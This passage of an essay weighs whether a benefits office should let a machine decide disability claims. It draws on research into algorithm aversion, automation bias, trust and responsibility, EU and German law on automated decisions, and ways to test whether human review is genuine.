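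Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their AGI score as a predictor of automation. They also distinguish AGI from what they call "Replacement AI", which would do almost every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine could take over disability claims long before it met either description. It could also meet their definition of AGI and still be worse at claims than the officers.

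## Why people accept or refuse machine decisions

Even if the contractor got his machine to make fewer mistakes than the officers, claimants might not want it to decide their claims and officers might not want to use it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice or decisions from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Some experiments have found the opposite: people followed advice more closely when they thought an algorithm produced it. The benefits office would like to know which reaction to expect, but it also needs to know whether acceptance is any evidence that a machine is reliable, because the contractor may well present it that way.

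### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three of them, people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from this information. Participants then chose whether the model's predictions or a person's (usually their own) would determine their cash bonus. Before choosing, some saw how the model's earlier predictions had turned out, some saw how the person's had, and others saw both or neither.

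The model's estimates of a student's percentile rank were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and people's were off by 27 to 29. In the other two experiments, which involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers, the model's errors were about half as large as people's. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had seen none of its predictions, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

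People were more forgiving of human mistakes. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen how their predictions turned out, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model also lost support when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

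Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because Dietvorst and colleagues had described the model as sophisticated and participants then saw it miss by 23 percentiles. Betting on a person who did worse than the model was less reasonable. Most participants who had equal confidence in the model and the person chose the person.

Officers who worked beside the machine for a month would see plenty of its mistakes. Showing them their own error rate as well might not change their minds, since many participants who saw both the model's errors and their own still turned against it, but giving them some control might. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, even by as little as two percentiles. Such a small adjustment can correct very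 little, so it could make officers happier with the machine without making decisions much better.

### Preferring the algorithm's advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice. If someone guesses that a man weighs 183 pounds, is told "163" as advice and changes the guess to 173, they have moved halfway, so the advice is given a weight of 0.5.

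In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, and then all received the same advice, which was a pound off. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other participants. People also preferred algorithms when they forecast the chart positions of songs and when they guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

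The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in the earlier experiments who had seen no results also tended to favour the model or to be indifferent. People's preferences also depend on whose judgement the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues offered a choice, 88% of people preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own, so apparent distrust of machines is partly confidence in one's own judgement.

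Experience made people less receptive to advice. Seventy professionals who worked in American national security gave little weight to advice from either a person or an algorithm. Because they largely ignored the algorithm's advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received it. If a benefits office's most experienced officers dismiss a machine's advice, they may know something about claims that it misses, or they may seldom take advice from anyone. To find out which, the office would have to examine the claims where the officers overruled the machine.

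Even people who prefer an algorithm's advice may not use it enough. In one experiment, some participants learned that an algorithm had based its estimate on 314 people's guesses. They would have done best to adopt that estimate outright, but on average they moved their own estimates about a third of the way toward it.

### Subjective tasks, moral decisions and unusual patients

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. The research, which included more than 1,400 people in online experiments and over 56,000 in the field, also showed that a task can be made to seem less subjective. Boston University's summary of the work, which has the same title, reports that people were more likely to click on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice when it presented quantifiable data as the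 best way to choose a partner. That claim did not make the algorithm any better at matching couples. A contractor that uses a machine to assess whether claimants can work could try the same approach by calling the machine's verdict on a claimant's pain a "functional capacity score".

People also object to machines on moral grounds. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked having machines make morally important decisions in all four fields, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray attributed this partly to people's tendency to believe that whoever makes a moral decision should be able to think and feel, and that machines can't fully do either. The objection was hard to remove, though limiting the machine to giving advice, or describing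 it as more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise.

People may also object to machine decisions because they expect algorithms to consider only consequences, as Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue. If that is their main objection, they might accept a system designed to visibly follow certain rules, such as never refusing one claimant to save money for others. Such rules wouldn't satisfy people who want a decision-maker with a mind.

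In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni and two colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a person was going to do it, and about 26% when a computer was. The researchers attributed such results to what they called uniqueness neglect, the fear that a machine will treat someone as an average case and miss what is different about them. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, or when the patient was somebody else.

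Longoni and colleagues also concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it outperformed doctors. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) disputed this in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, using the same data. In three of the experiments, people had rated their preference between a human provider and an AI from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. On average, they preferred the AI when it was more accurate. Average ratings were between 4.64 and 5.25, depending on the medical task, when the AI was slightly more accurate, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much more accurate.

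Longoni's group had compared these ratings with those for a superior human provider, which were even higher. People evidently rated the AI lower because it was an AI, but accuracy had a two to three times larger effect. The choices were hypothetical, and participants accepted the accuracy figures they were given, whereas a claimant might not believe the contractor's figures.

The warehouse worker would be right to fear being treated as an average case, since the form doesn't suit his illness, but he might fear the same from an overworked officer.

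### Which conditions reconcile the results

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Each study compared people's reactions to AI and to humans in a particular situation. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in that situation compared with humans, and how much the situation seemed to call for personalization, meaning treating someone as an individual. The researchers predicted that people would prefer AI only where it seems more capable than humans and personalization seems unnecessary.

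The table shows the average preference in each combination after Qin and colleagues removed eight extreme results. Positive numbers favour AI.

| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI doesn't seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

These numbers are values of Cohen's d, the difference between the average reactions to AI and to humans divided by the typical spread of individual reactions. The preferences are real but not overwhelming in either direction. If reactions follow a bell curve, a value of 0.27 means that a random person's rating of the AI would be higher than another random person's rating of the human about 58% of the time. At −0.43, it would be higher about 38% of the time.

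The framework fits the earlier experiments fairly well. Estimating a weight from a photograph is impersonal, and people expect an algorithm to be good at it. Once they have seen an algorithm make mistakes, they think it less capable and avoid it. They probably also doubt its ability at subjective tasks. Patients may think the machine is capable but want it to consider their own circumstances. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for predicting a product's sales but are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer, although it does so at least as well as people.

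Qin and colleagues also tried to explain the results by how much logical reasoning or emotion each task involves. They could not use either factor to identify when people prefer AI, whether they combined the two with each other or with their original ratings. It is therefore too simple to say that people accept machines for logical tasks and refuse them for emotional ones.

Pezzo and Beckstead's point is harder to fit into the framework. Medical treatment seems to call for personalization, yet patients preferred the AI when they knew it was more accurate. One explanation is that a coder's general impression that AI is capable is quite different from a precise statement that this machine makes fewer mistakes than this doctor. The office might therefore win over more claimants by showing them audited error rates than the framework alone suggests.

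Results also vary widely around these averages. Even where both conditions hold, the researchers' calculations imply that a new study could plausibly find anything from a slight aversion to a strong preference for AI. All the articles in the analysis date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss their own circumstances with them. In another meta-analysis, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21), but argued that this aversion is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

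People on different sides of a decision may also disagree about whether it is personal. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter regards sorting applications as routine, while the applicants regard them as very personal. The office's managers might similarly see 1,000 files to sort, while each claimant sees an account of his own illness, so a survey of managers would be a poor guide to what claimants will accept.

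### Where American opinion stands

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether they were open to AI doing eight tasks, including these four (*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The remaining respondents in each row were unsure or didn't answer.

| Task | AI alone | AI with a human's final review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
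| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |

Of the eight tasks, people most opposed using AI for insurance claims, the task most like the office's. This is a little surprising, because a wrong decision on a claim can usually be reversed, while a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. Perhaps people assume that an insurer would use AI to save money at their expense, whereas a doctor wants the right answer too. If so, they distrust the insurer as much as the machine, and a more accurate machine wouldn't reassure them.

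Expectations about accuracy don't seem to explain all the opposition to AI in diagnosis. Although 41% were not open to it even if a human reviewed the diagnosis, only 24% thought AI would make diagnoses less accurate. 29% thought it would make them more accurate, and 31% weren't sure. Opinion was much more negative about AI's effect on the relationship between patients and doctors, which 47% expected to get worse and 10% expected to improve.

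Familiarity with technology doesn't guarantee approval of AI. Among adults under 30, the share who expected AI to lead to worse health for patients rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Over the same period, people aged 65 and over became more optimistic. The office can't assume that resistance will fade as younger claimants replace older ones.

### Explanations and trust

Offices often hope to reduce resistance by explaining how a machine reached its decision. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release, describes an experiment in which researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

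On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. The scale's midpoint is 4, so on average, people who received explanations leaned only slightly towards trusting the process and still leaned towards appealing. The press release's headline, that people trust such rulings if someone explains the AI, is therefore too strong.

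Explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between the two. Trust rose even though participants had learned nothing about how often the AI was wrong. People have good reason to value a court that explains its rulings, but feeling respected is not evidence that a ruling was right. The reported results don't separate correct rulings from mistaken ones, so the experiment can't show that explanations helped anyone tell them apart.

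A courteous explanation could hide a machine's mistakes by discouraging appeals. Suppose a benefits office uses a machine that refuses 300 claims, 60 of them wrongly, and half of all refused claimants appeal. The office receives 150 appeals, 30 of them from people it should have paid. It then adds a courteous explanation to each refusal letter, and only a third appeal. If the explanation deters everyone equally, the office receives 100 appeals, 20 of them from people it should have paid. Managers may conclude from the drop in appeals that the machine has improved, even though its decisions are the same and ten more people are left without money they were entitled to.

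A better explanation would deter appeals only from people the office had refused correctly. If the warehouse worker's letter says he was refused because he was well on the day of his assessment, he knows what to contest and can send his employer's record of sick leave. A letter that describes the machine's training in general terms gives him nothing to contest. The office could test its explanations by attaching them to refusals that its reviewers have already found right or wrong, then asking readers whether they would appeal. A good explanation should widen the gap between the share who would appeal wrong refusals and the share who would appeal correct ones.

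Some evidence suggests that explanations don't help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with an AI suggesting answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestion whether it was right or wrong. A claimant has an advantage over these participants, because he knows facts about his own case and has a strong incentive to check the decision.

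### Relying on machines too much

Over-reliance means following a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People who say they distrust machines may still do this when an answer is already in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

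This result suggests that the most popular option in Pew's survey, accepting AI if a human makes the final review, is less safe than it sounds. People who choose it presumably expect the reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes. The machine in the office's trial made 130 errors in 1,000 claims. If officers corrected only a fifth of these, as the least experienced radiologists might, 104 would remain. Because claims differ from scans, the office should measure its own officers' correction rate. It could insert known errors among the machine's recommendations and count how many the officers correct.

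People can also keep relying on a machine after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues set off alarms and filled a corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Some may have guessed that the experimenters wouldn't put them in real danger. Even so, the participants behaved very differently from the people who refused to bet on a forecasting model after seeing its mistakes. Those people could calmly choose an alternative, but someone in a smoky corridor or an officer with forty files to finish by five o'clock has little time to look for one.

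Difficulty may have a similar effect. Input's *Researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans* describes an experiment in which 1,500 people decided whether a human's or an algorithm's count of a crowd was more likely to be right. They favoured the algorithm more as the crowds grew. This isn't necessarily over-reliance, because a program may be better at counting large crowds. But people are least able to notice a machine's mistakes on the tasks they find hardest. At the office, those would often be the borderline claims, where most disagreements between the officer and the machine occurred.

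In Qin and colleagues' analysis, the preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did, so people do not always complain about machines and then obey them. Acceptance seems to depend more on whether someone is choosing a decision-maker in advance or deciding whether to overturn an answer a machine has already given.

### Which objections better performance would answer

Suppose 400 of the office's claimants object to the machine, and the office asks each of them whether they would still object if an independent audit showed that the machine made half as many mistakes as the officers. Perhaps 150 would drop their objection. They were worried about wrong decisions, and the office can address that worry by improving the machine and publishing credible results. This group could be large, judging by the patients who preferred an AI once they knew it was more accurate.

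Claimants who fear being treated as an average case need more than an overall accuracy figure, because a machine can halve its total errors while getting worse at rare or relapsing illnesses. The office would have to publish separate results for unusual claims. Good results would satisfy some claimants. Others would want to explain themselves to somebody even if the machine already had every relevant fact. An interview with an officer before the decision would help them more than another improvement in accuracy.

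Better performance could even strengthen some objections, because an officer who fears for her job has more to fear from a machine that does it well. Qin and colleagues found that people in countries with low unemployment were more favourable to AI. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu said that people who worry about AI replacing them are less likely to embrace it. That explanation is plausible, but countries with low unemployment differ in many other ways too.

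People may object to a machine deciding their claims even if it makes no errors, but such an objection isn't necessarily a good one. A claimant might refuse to let a woman or a foreigner decide his claim, however competent they were, and the office would rightly ignore him. The office has to examine the reason for each objection. The widow has a good reason, because the office promised her that someone would consider her circumstances. A claimant who simply dislikes machines has a weaker reason, especially if accommodating him makes other people wait months longer for their money.

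## Choosing which decisions to hand over, and who answers for them

Some claimants may say they don't trust the machine. The office could publish the machine's error rates, but several philosophers would reply that this doesn't answer the objection, because a machine isn't the kind of thing a person can trust, even if it never makes a mistake.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier drew the distinction behind this view, between trust and mere reliance, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People who trust someone give that person power over something they care about, with some freedom to decide how to look after it, and count on the person not to use that power to harm them. They can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on someone can only be disappointed. For example, the philosopher Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier wrote that if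 he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they weren't counting on any goodwill towards them.

The ethicist Mark Ryan applied this to machines in *In AI We Trust* (2020), which criticised an EU expert group for promoting "trustworthy AI". Some accounts base trust on the other party's feelings towards us, and others on their responsibility for what they do. Ryan argued that AI has neither. A "rational" account requires only a well-founded prediction that the other party will perform. AI can meet that requirement, but Ryan considered this reliance rather than trust. He worried that calling a machine trustworthy diverts attention from the people who build and use it.

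Joshua Hatherley reached a similar conclusion about medicine in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020). If machines become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have good reason to defer to them, and patients will rely on a machine where they used to trust a person.

The benefits office has less of this kind of trust to lose because claimants never meet the officer who reads their file, but they can still trust or distrust the office itself. Under Baier's test, such trust is unhealthy to the extent that one side depends on something about the other that would weaken if the other knew about this dependence. An office that saves money because wrongly refused people rarely appeal would fail this test, since they would probably appeal if they knew the office was counting on them not to.

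In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in believing a program's result because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the steps. The evidence for reliability includes checks that the program does what its designers intended, comparisons with known results, and a record of past successes and failures. Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), but added that a good reason to believe a diagnosis doesn't settle how to treat the patient.

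Much of this disagreement is about the word "trust", which Durán uses for what Baier would call well-founded reliance. He answers the objection that the office must understand how the machine works inside before using it. But a record of success supports belief only about claims like those tested, and the office's record depends on its reviewers' opinions.

### The responsibility gap

If the machine can't betray a claimant, it presumably can't deserve blame either. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody else will deserve it. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person knew enough about what was happening and had some control over it. A manufacturer answers for a machine that behaves as designed, and an operator answers for misusing it. But a learning machine acts on patterns that neither chose or could predict. Matthias concluded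 that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Suppose the machine refuses the warehouse worker's claim because his letter is short. The contractor never wrote such a rule, no officer saw the claim, and the manager bought a system that had passed its tests. Each of them could truthfully say they didn't choose this refusal.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that this leaves a gap in responsibility. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road. For other harms, they blame the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine into use without making it acceptably safe. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible can also mean asking for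 reasons or demanding improvement, and that some of these practices remain possible when blame seems out of place.

The critics have the better argument about the benefits office. Researchers have known for years that machines learn shortcuts, so a manager who never tested for them would be at fault even though she couldn't have predicted this one. The office also owes the worker his money whether or not anyone was to blame. Matthias's problem remains in a more practical form, because a contractor, a manager and an officer can each blame the other two while the worker waits to be paid.

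### When a score becomes the decision

The contractor could try to avoid these questions by selling the machine as an adviser. The machine would score each claim, an officer would sign the result, and the office could say that a person had decided.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, concerned a woman whose loan application a lender had rejected after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score to her and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

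Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that the score could itself be such a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. In its press release on the ruling, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court said the score played a "determining role" in the banks' decisions.

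The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. Someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed the applicant that information, and the bank generally couldn't have supplied it. A benefits office couldn't supply it either if its contractor kept the machine's workings secret.

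The ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Two offices could therefore buy the same machine, and one could break the law while the other complied. A high rate of agreement with the machine isn't enough to show that officers depend on it, since the officer in the trial agreed with it on 88% of claims without seeing its answers. If agreement rose to 99% once officers saw the recommendations, cutting disagreements from 12 in every 100 claims to one, that would be much better evidence that the recommendations were determining the outcomes.

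The CJEU interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The safeguards must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, which every disability file contains. An office in the EU would need either the claimant's explicit consent or legislation that serves a substantial public interest. Legislation would be the safer basis, because someone who can't pay their rent is hardly free to refuse consent.

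The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by the member states dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing article still applies.

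Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. But the article doesn't require a person to decide each case, so a system with a working stop button could still refuse benefits to hundreds of people by itself.

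These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. The EU postponed them through an amendment, which it adopted on 29 June according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), a Greek report on the parliamentary vote, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the office's, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component.

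A narrower California law, from September 2026, prohibits firing decisions made by AI alone. Employers can evade rules that use words such as "alone" or "solely" by having a manager approve every recommendation without reading it. The paperwork will look the same as if the manager had considered each one.

### Testing whether the review is real

In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, Karen Yeung warned that people who supervise automated systems may be reluctant to intervene, and may become "moral crumple zones", blamed for something they only partly control. Susienka quotes this warning in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) and doubts that supervisors will often override a machine unless their incentives change.

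The office can find out by deliberately giving its officers wrong recommendations. It could take 50 closed claims on which its reviewers agree, attach a wrong recommendation to each with the usual fluent explanation, and mix them into the officers' work over several months. The officers would know about the tests but not which files were used, and the office would intercept their decisions on those files before they affected anyone. Airports similarly test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

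Suppose the officers catch 15 of the 50 errors, or 30%. With so few files, their true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. The office should also give the same files to other officers without any recommendation. If those officers decide 45 correctly, the files aren't especially hard, and the recommendations are misleading officers who would otherwise have been right. The office should also count how often officers reverse correct recommendations, because an officer who overruled every recommendation would catch all 50 errors.

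Even a careful reviewer will miss some of the machine's errors. In the trial, the officer made the same mistake as the machine on 60 of its 130 errors. If she reviewed every recommendation as carefully as she decides claims on her own, she would catch about 70 of the 130, or 54%. A catch rate of 54% on the machine's real errors would therefore show that her review was genuine, though a claimant would probably expect more from the words "checked by an officer".

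The inserted errors also need to be rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Officers who find an inserted error in every third file will stay alert, and the office will overestimate how well they do in an ordinary week.

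If officers do badly, the office could have them record their own decision before they see the machine's. Chappidi and colleagues discuss this kind of "cognitive forcing" as one of the choices designers of these systems face. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. It also saves hardly any of an officer's time, because she has to read the whole file before she decides. The office may do better to let the machine decide some claims and have officers decide the others properly than to pay for a weak review of all of them.

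### Whether people have a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found no general justification for a right to have a human, rather than a machine, make the state's decisions about you. He considered people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are badly reasoned or take too little account of the individual, harmful effects on others, and the power that algorithms give to those who control them. He thought that other remedies would better address inaccurate or poorly reasoned decisions, and that putting a person in charge of each case wouldn't correct an imbalance of power. He tentatively concluded that the evidence favored a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

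Huq's argument implies that claimants should have the officer decide their claims rather than the contractor's machine, because she made fewer errors. It also implies that they would lose this reason for preferring her if the machine became more accurate than she is.

Susienka argues that handing decisions to AI loses something even if the machine treats everyone more fairly and its decision is correct and unbiased. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them, including "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as persons. She thinks that a person who appreciates what a life sentence means for the defendant should decide whether to impose it, and should bear the moral weight of that decision. Sending everybody to a machine would treat them alike but wouldn't provide this. She also thinks that people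 who stop making such decisions gradually lose their sense of responsibility for their society, including the habit of asking whether its laws are good.

Susienka's argument is most convincing for decisions like her example, where there is already a relationship and a great deal is at stake. It is less convincing for an officer who handles forty files a day and has never met the claimant. Even if the claimant needs recognition from the officer, he gets little of it now. Susienka also says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which is too strong. A doctor who tells a patient that most people with his illness relapse within a year gives him useful information about his own prospects. The danger is in deciding on that basis alone and ignoring what is different about him. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and would leave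 it to public debate to decide which.

Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argued in 2026 that AI can't fill the role of a judge. She thinks anything with all the necessary abilities could in principle be appointed, including a machine. A judge has to question people and decide whom to believe, apply the law where it leaves room for interpretation, and justify the result by standards that other lawyers accept. In her example, residents of a small town sue a chemical company over polluted groundwater, and the judge must deal with distressed families and scientists who contradict one another. Paar thinks AI lacks the understanding this work requires and probably always will, because the obstacle is how AI works rather than how powerful it is.

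Her prediction that this will probably never change is the weakest part of her argument. It depends on the same unresolved dispute about understanding as Smith's account of judgement. In one of Posner and Saran's experiments, GPT-5 has already followed the law more consistently than federal judges. Judges are also worse at reading people than her account suggests they need to be. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people told lies from truth only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a judge can also find facts by noticing that nobody has asked about the worker's bad days and asking about them.

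Huq and Paar disagree less about the benefits office than about courts. Officers there decide from documents without questioning anyone, so Paar's argument gives little reason to keep them deciding claims where the documents leave no doubt. It gives a much better reason to have a person hear appeals, where the claimant may need to explain something the form had no room for. Someone who agrees with Huq could also accept a human hearing, provided that it corrects mistakes.

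### Dividing the thousand claims

The trial suggests letting the machine decide the 800 clear claims and officers decide the 200 borderline ones. The officer and the machine disagreed on 20 clear claims, where each was right ten times, and on 100 borderline claims, where the officer was right 60 times. Dividing the claims this way would produce 110 errors: 60 that both would make, ten more by the machine on clear claims, and 40 more by officers on borderline ones. Officers deciding every claim would make the same number of errors, but under the division they would read only a fifth of the files.

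The total number of errors is the same, but ten claimants whose claims the officer would have decided correctly now get the wrong answer, while ten others now get the right one. The tie depends on only 20 disagreements, so in another thousand claims either side could easily make a few more errors than the other.

In the trial, people had marked the borderline claims in advance. If officers have to open every file to do that, most of the saving disappears, so the machine would need to sort the claims itself. It might sort some wrongly, for example by sending officers 200 claims that include 50 clear ones and keeping 50 borderline ones.

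| Arrangement | Files officers read | Errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | 1,000 | 110 |
| Machine decides everything | 0 | 130 |
| Machine decides all 800 clear claims | 200 | 110 |
| Machine keeps 50 typical borderline claims | 200 | 115 |
| Machine keeps 50 borderline claims that it tends to get wrong | 200 | 130 |

If the 50 are typical borderline claims, the machine makes 15 errors that an officer would have avoided and avoids ten that an officer would have made, so the total rises by five. But a machine that misjudges relapsing illnesses may do so with high confidence. In the last row, it makes 30 errors that an officer would have avoided and avoids ten that an officer would have made. The office then does no better than if it had given the machine every claim, though it is still paying officers to read 200 files. The office should test the sorting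 separately, using claims that its reviewers consider borderline but that look simple on the form.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that software can usefully sort scans by risk. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 on about 80,000 women. For half of them, software estimated the risk in each scan, and one radiologist read the lower-risk scans while two read the riskiest. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan. Screening with the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. A person still read every scan, so the trial supports using a machine to decide where people should spend their time more than letting the machine decide alone.

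German law has two rules of the kind the office is looking for. The general administrative code permits fully automated decisions only where legislation allows them and the authority has no discretion or room for assessment. That would probably exclude a standard such as "unable to sustain regular employment". For social benefits, a separate provision permits fully automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The second rule is more practical for an office with many clear claims, but it works only if a person or system detects when there is such a reason.

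No division of this kind removes the 60 shared errors, because the machine learned from officers' decisions and an officer who rereads the same file will probably repeat the mistake. The reviewers found these errors with fresh medical evidence. If 25 of the 60 turned out to involve relapsing illnesses, the office could use some of the time it had saved to give everyone with such an illness a second assessment.

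### Stakes, reversibility and appeals

A count of errors gives a wrong approval and a wrong refusal the same weight. The office may decide that a wrong refusal is worse, and let the machine approve clear claims but leave every refusal to an officer. If 600 of the 800 clear claims are approvals, officers would then read 400 files instead of 200. The total number of errors would change by at most ten, because that is the most that moving clear claims between the machine and an officer can add or remove.

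The US Supreme Court weighed similar considerations in *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), after the government stopped a man's disability benefits without a hearing. The court considered the harm to the claimant, the risk of a mistake, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. It decided that a hearing could come after the benefits stopped, partly because disability decisions depend largely on medical reports and a successful claimant receives back pay. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v Kelly*, it had required a hearing before the state cut off welfare, because people who depend on it may have nothing to live on while they wait.

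A refusal can be formally reversed with back pay, but the money won't restore a home the claimant has lost in the meantime. If the office wants to treat machine refusals as reversible, it could decide appeals within a couple of weeks, or make provisional payments to people who would otherwise be destitute.

*Mathews* also shows how appeal statistics can mislead. Depending on how the parties counted, the reversal rate ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed through the later stages. Neither figure is the error rate, because some people with good claims never appeal. An appeal also does little good if the reviewer has only the original file and the habits that the machine learned from. The reviewer needs new evidence, the power to change the result, and time to talk to the claimant.

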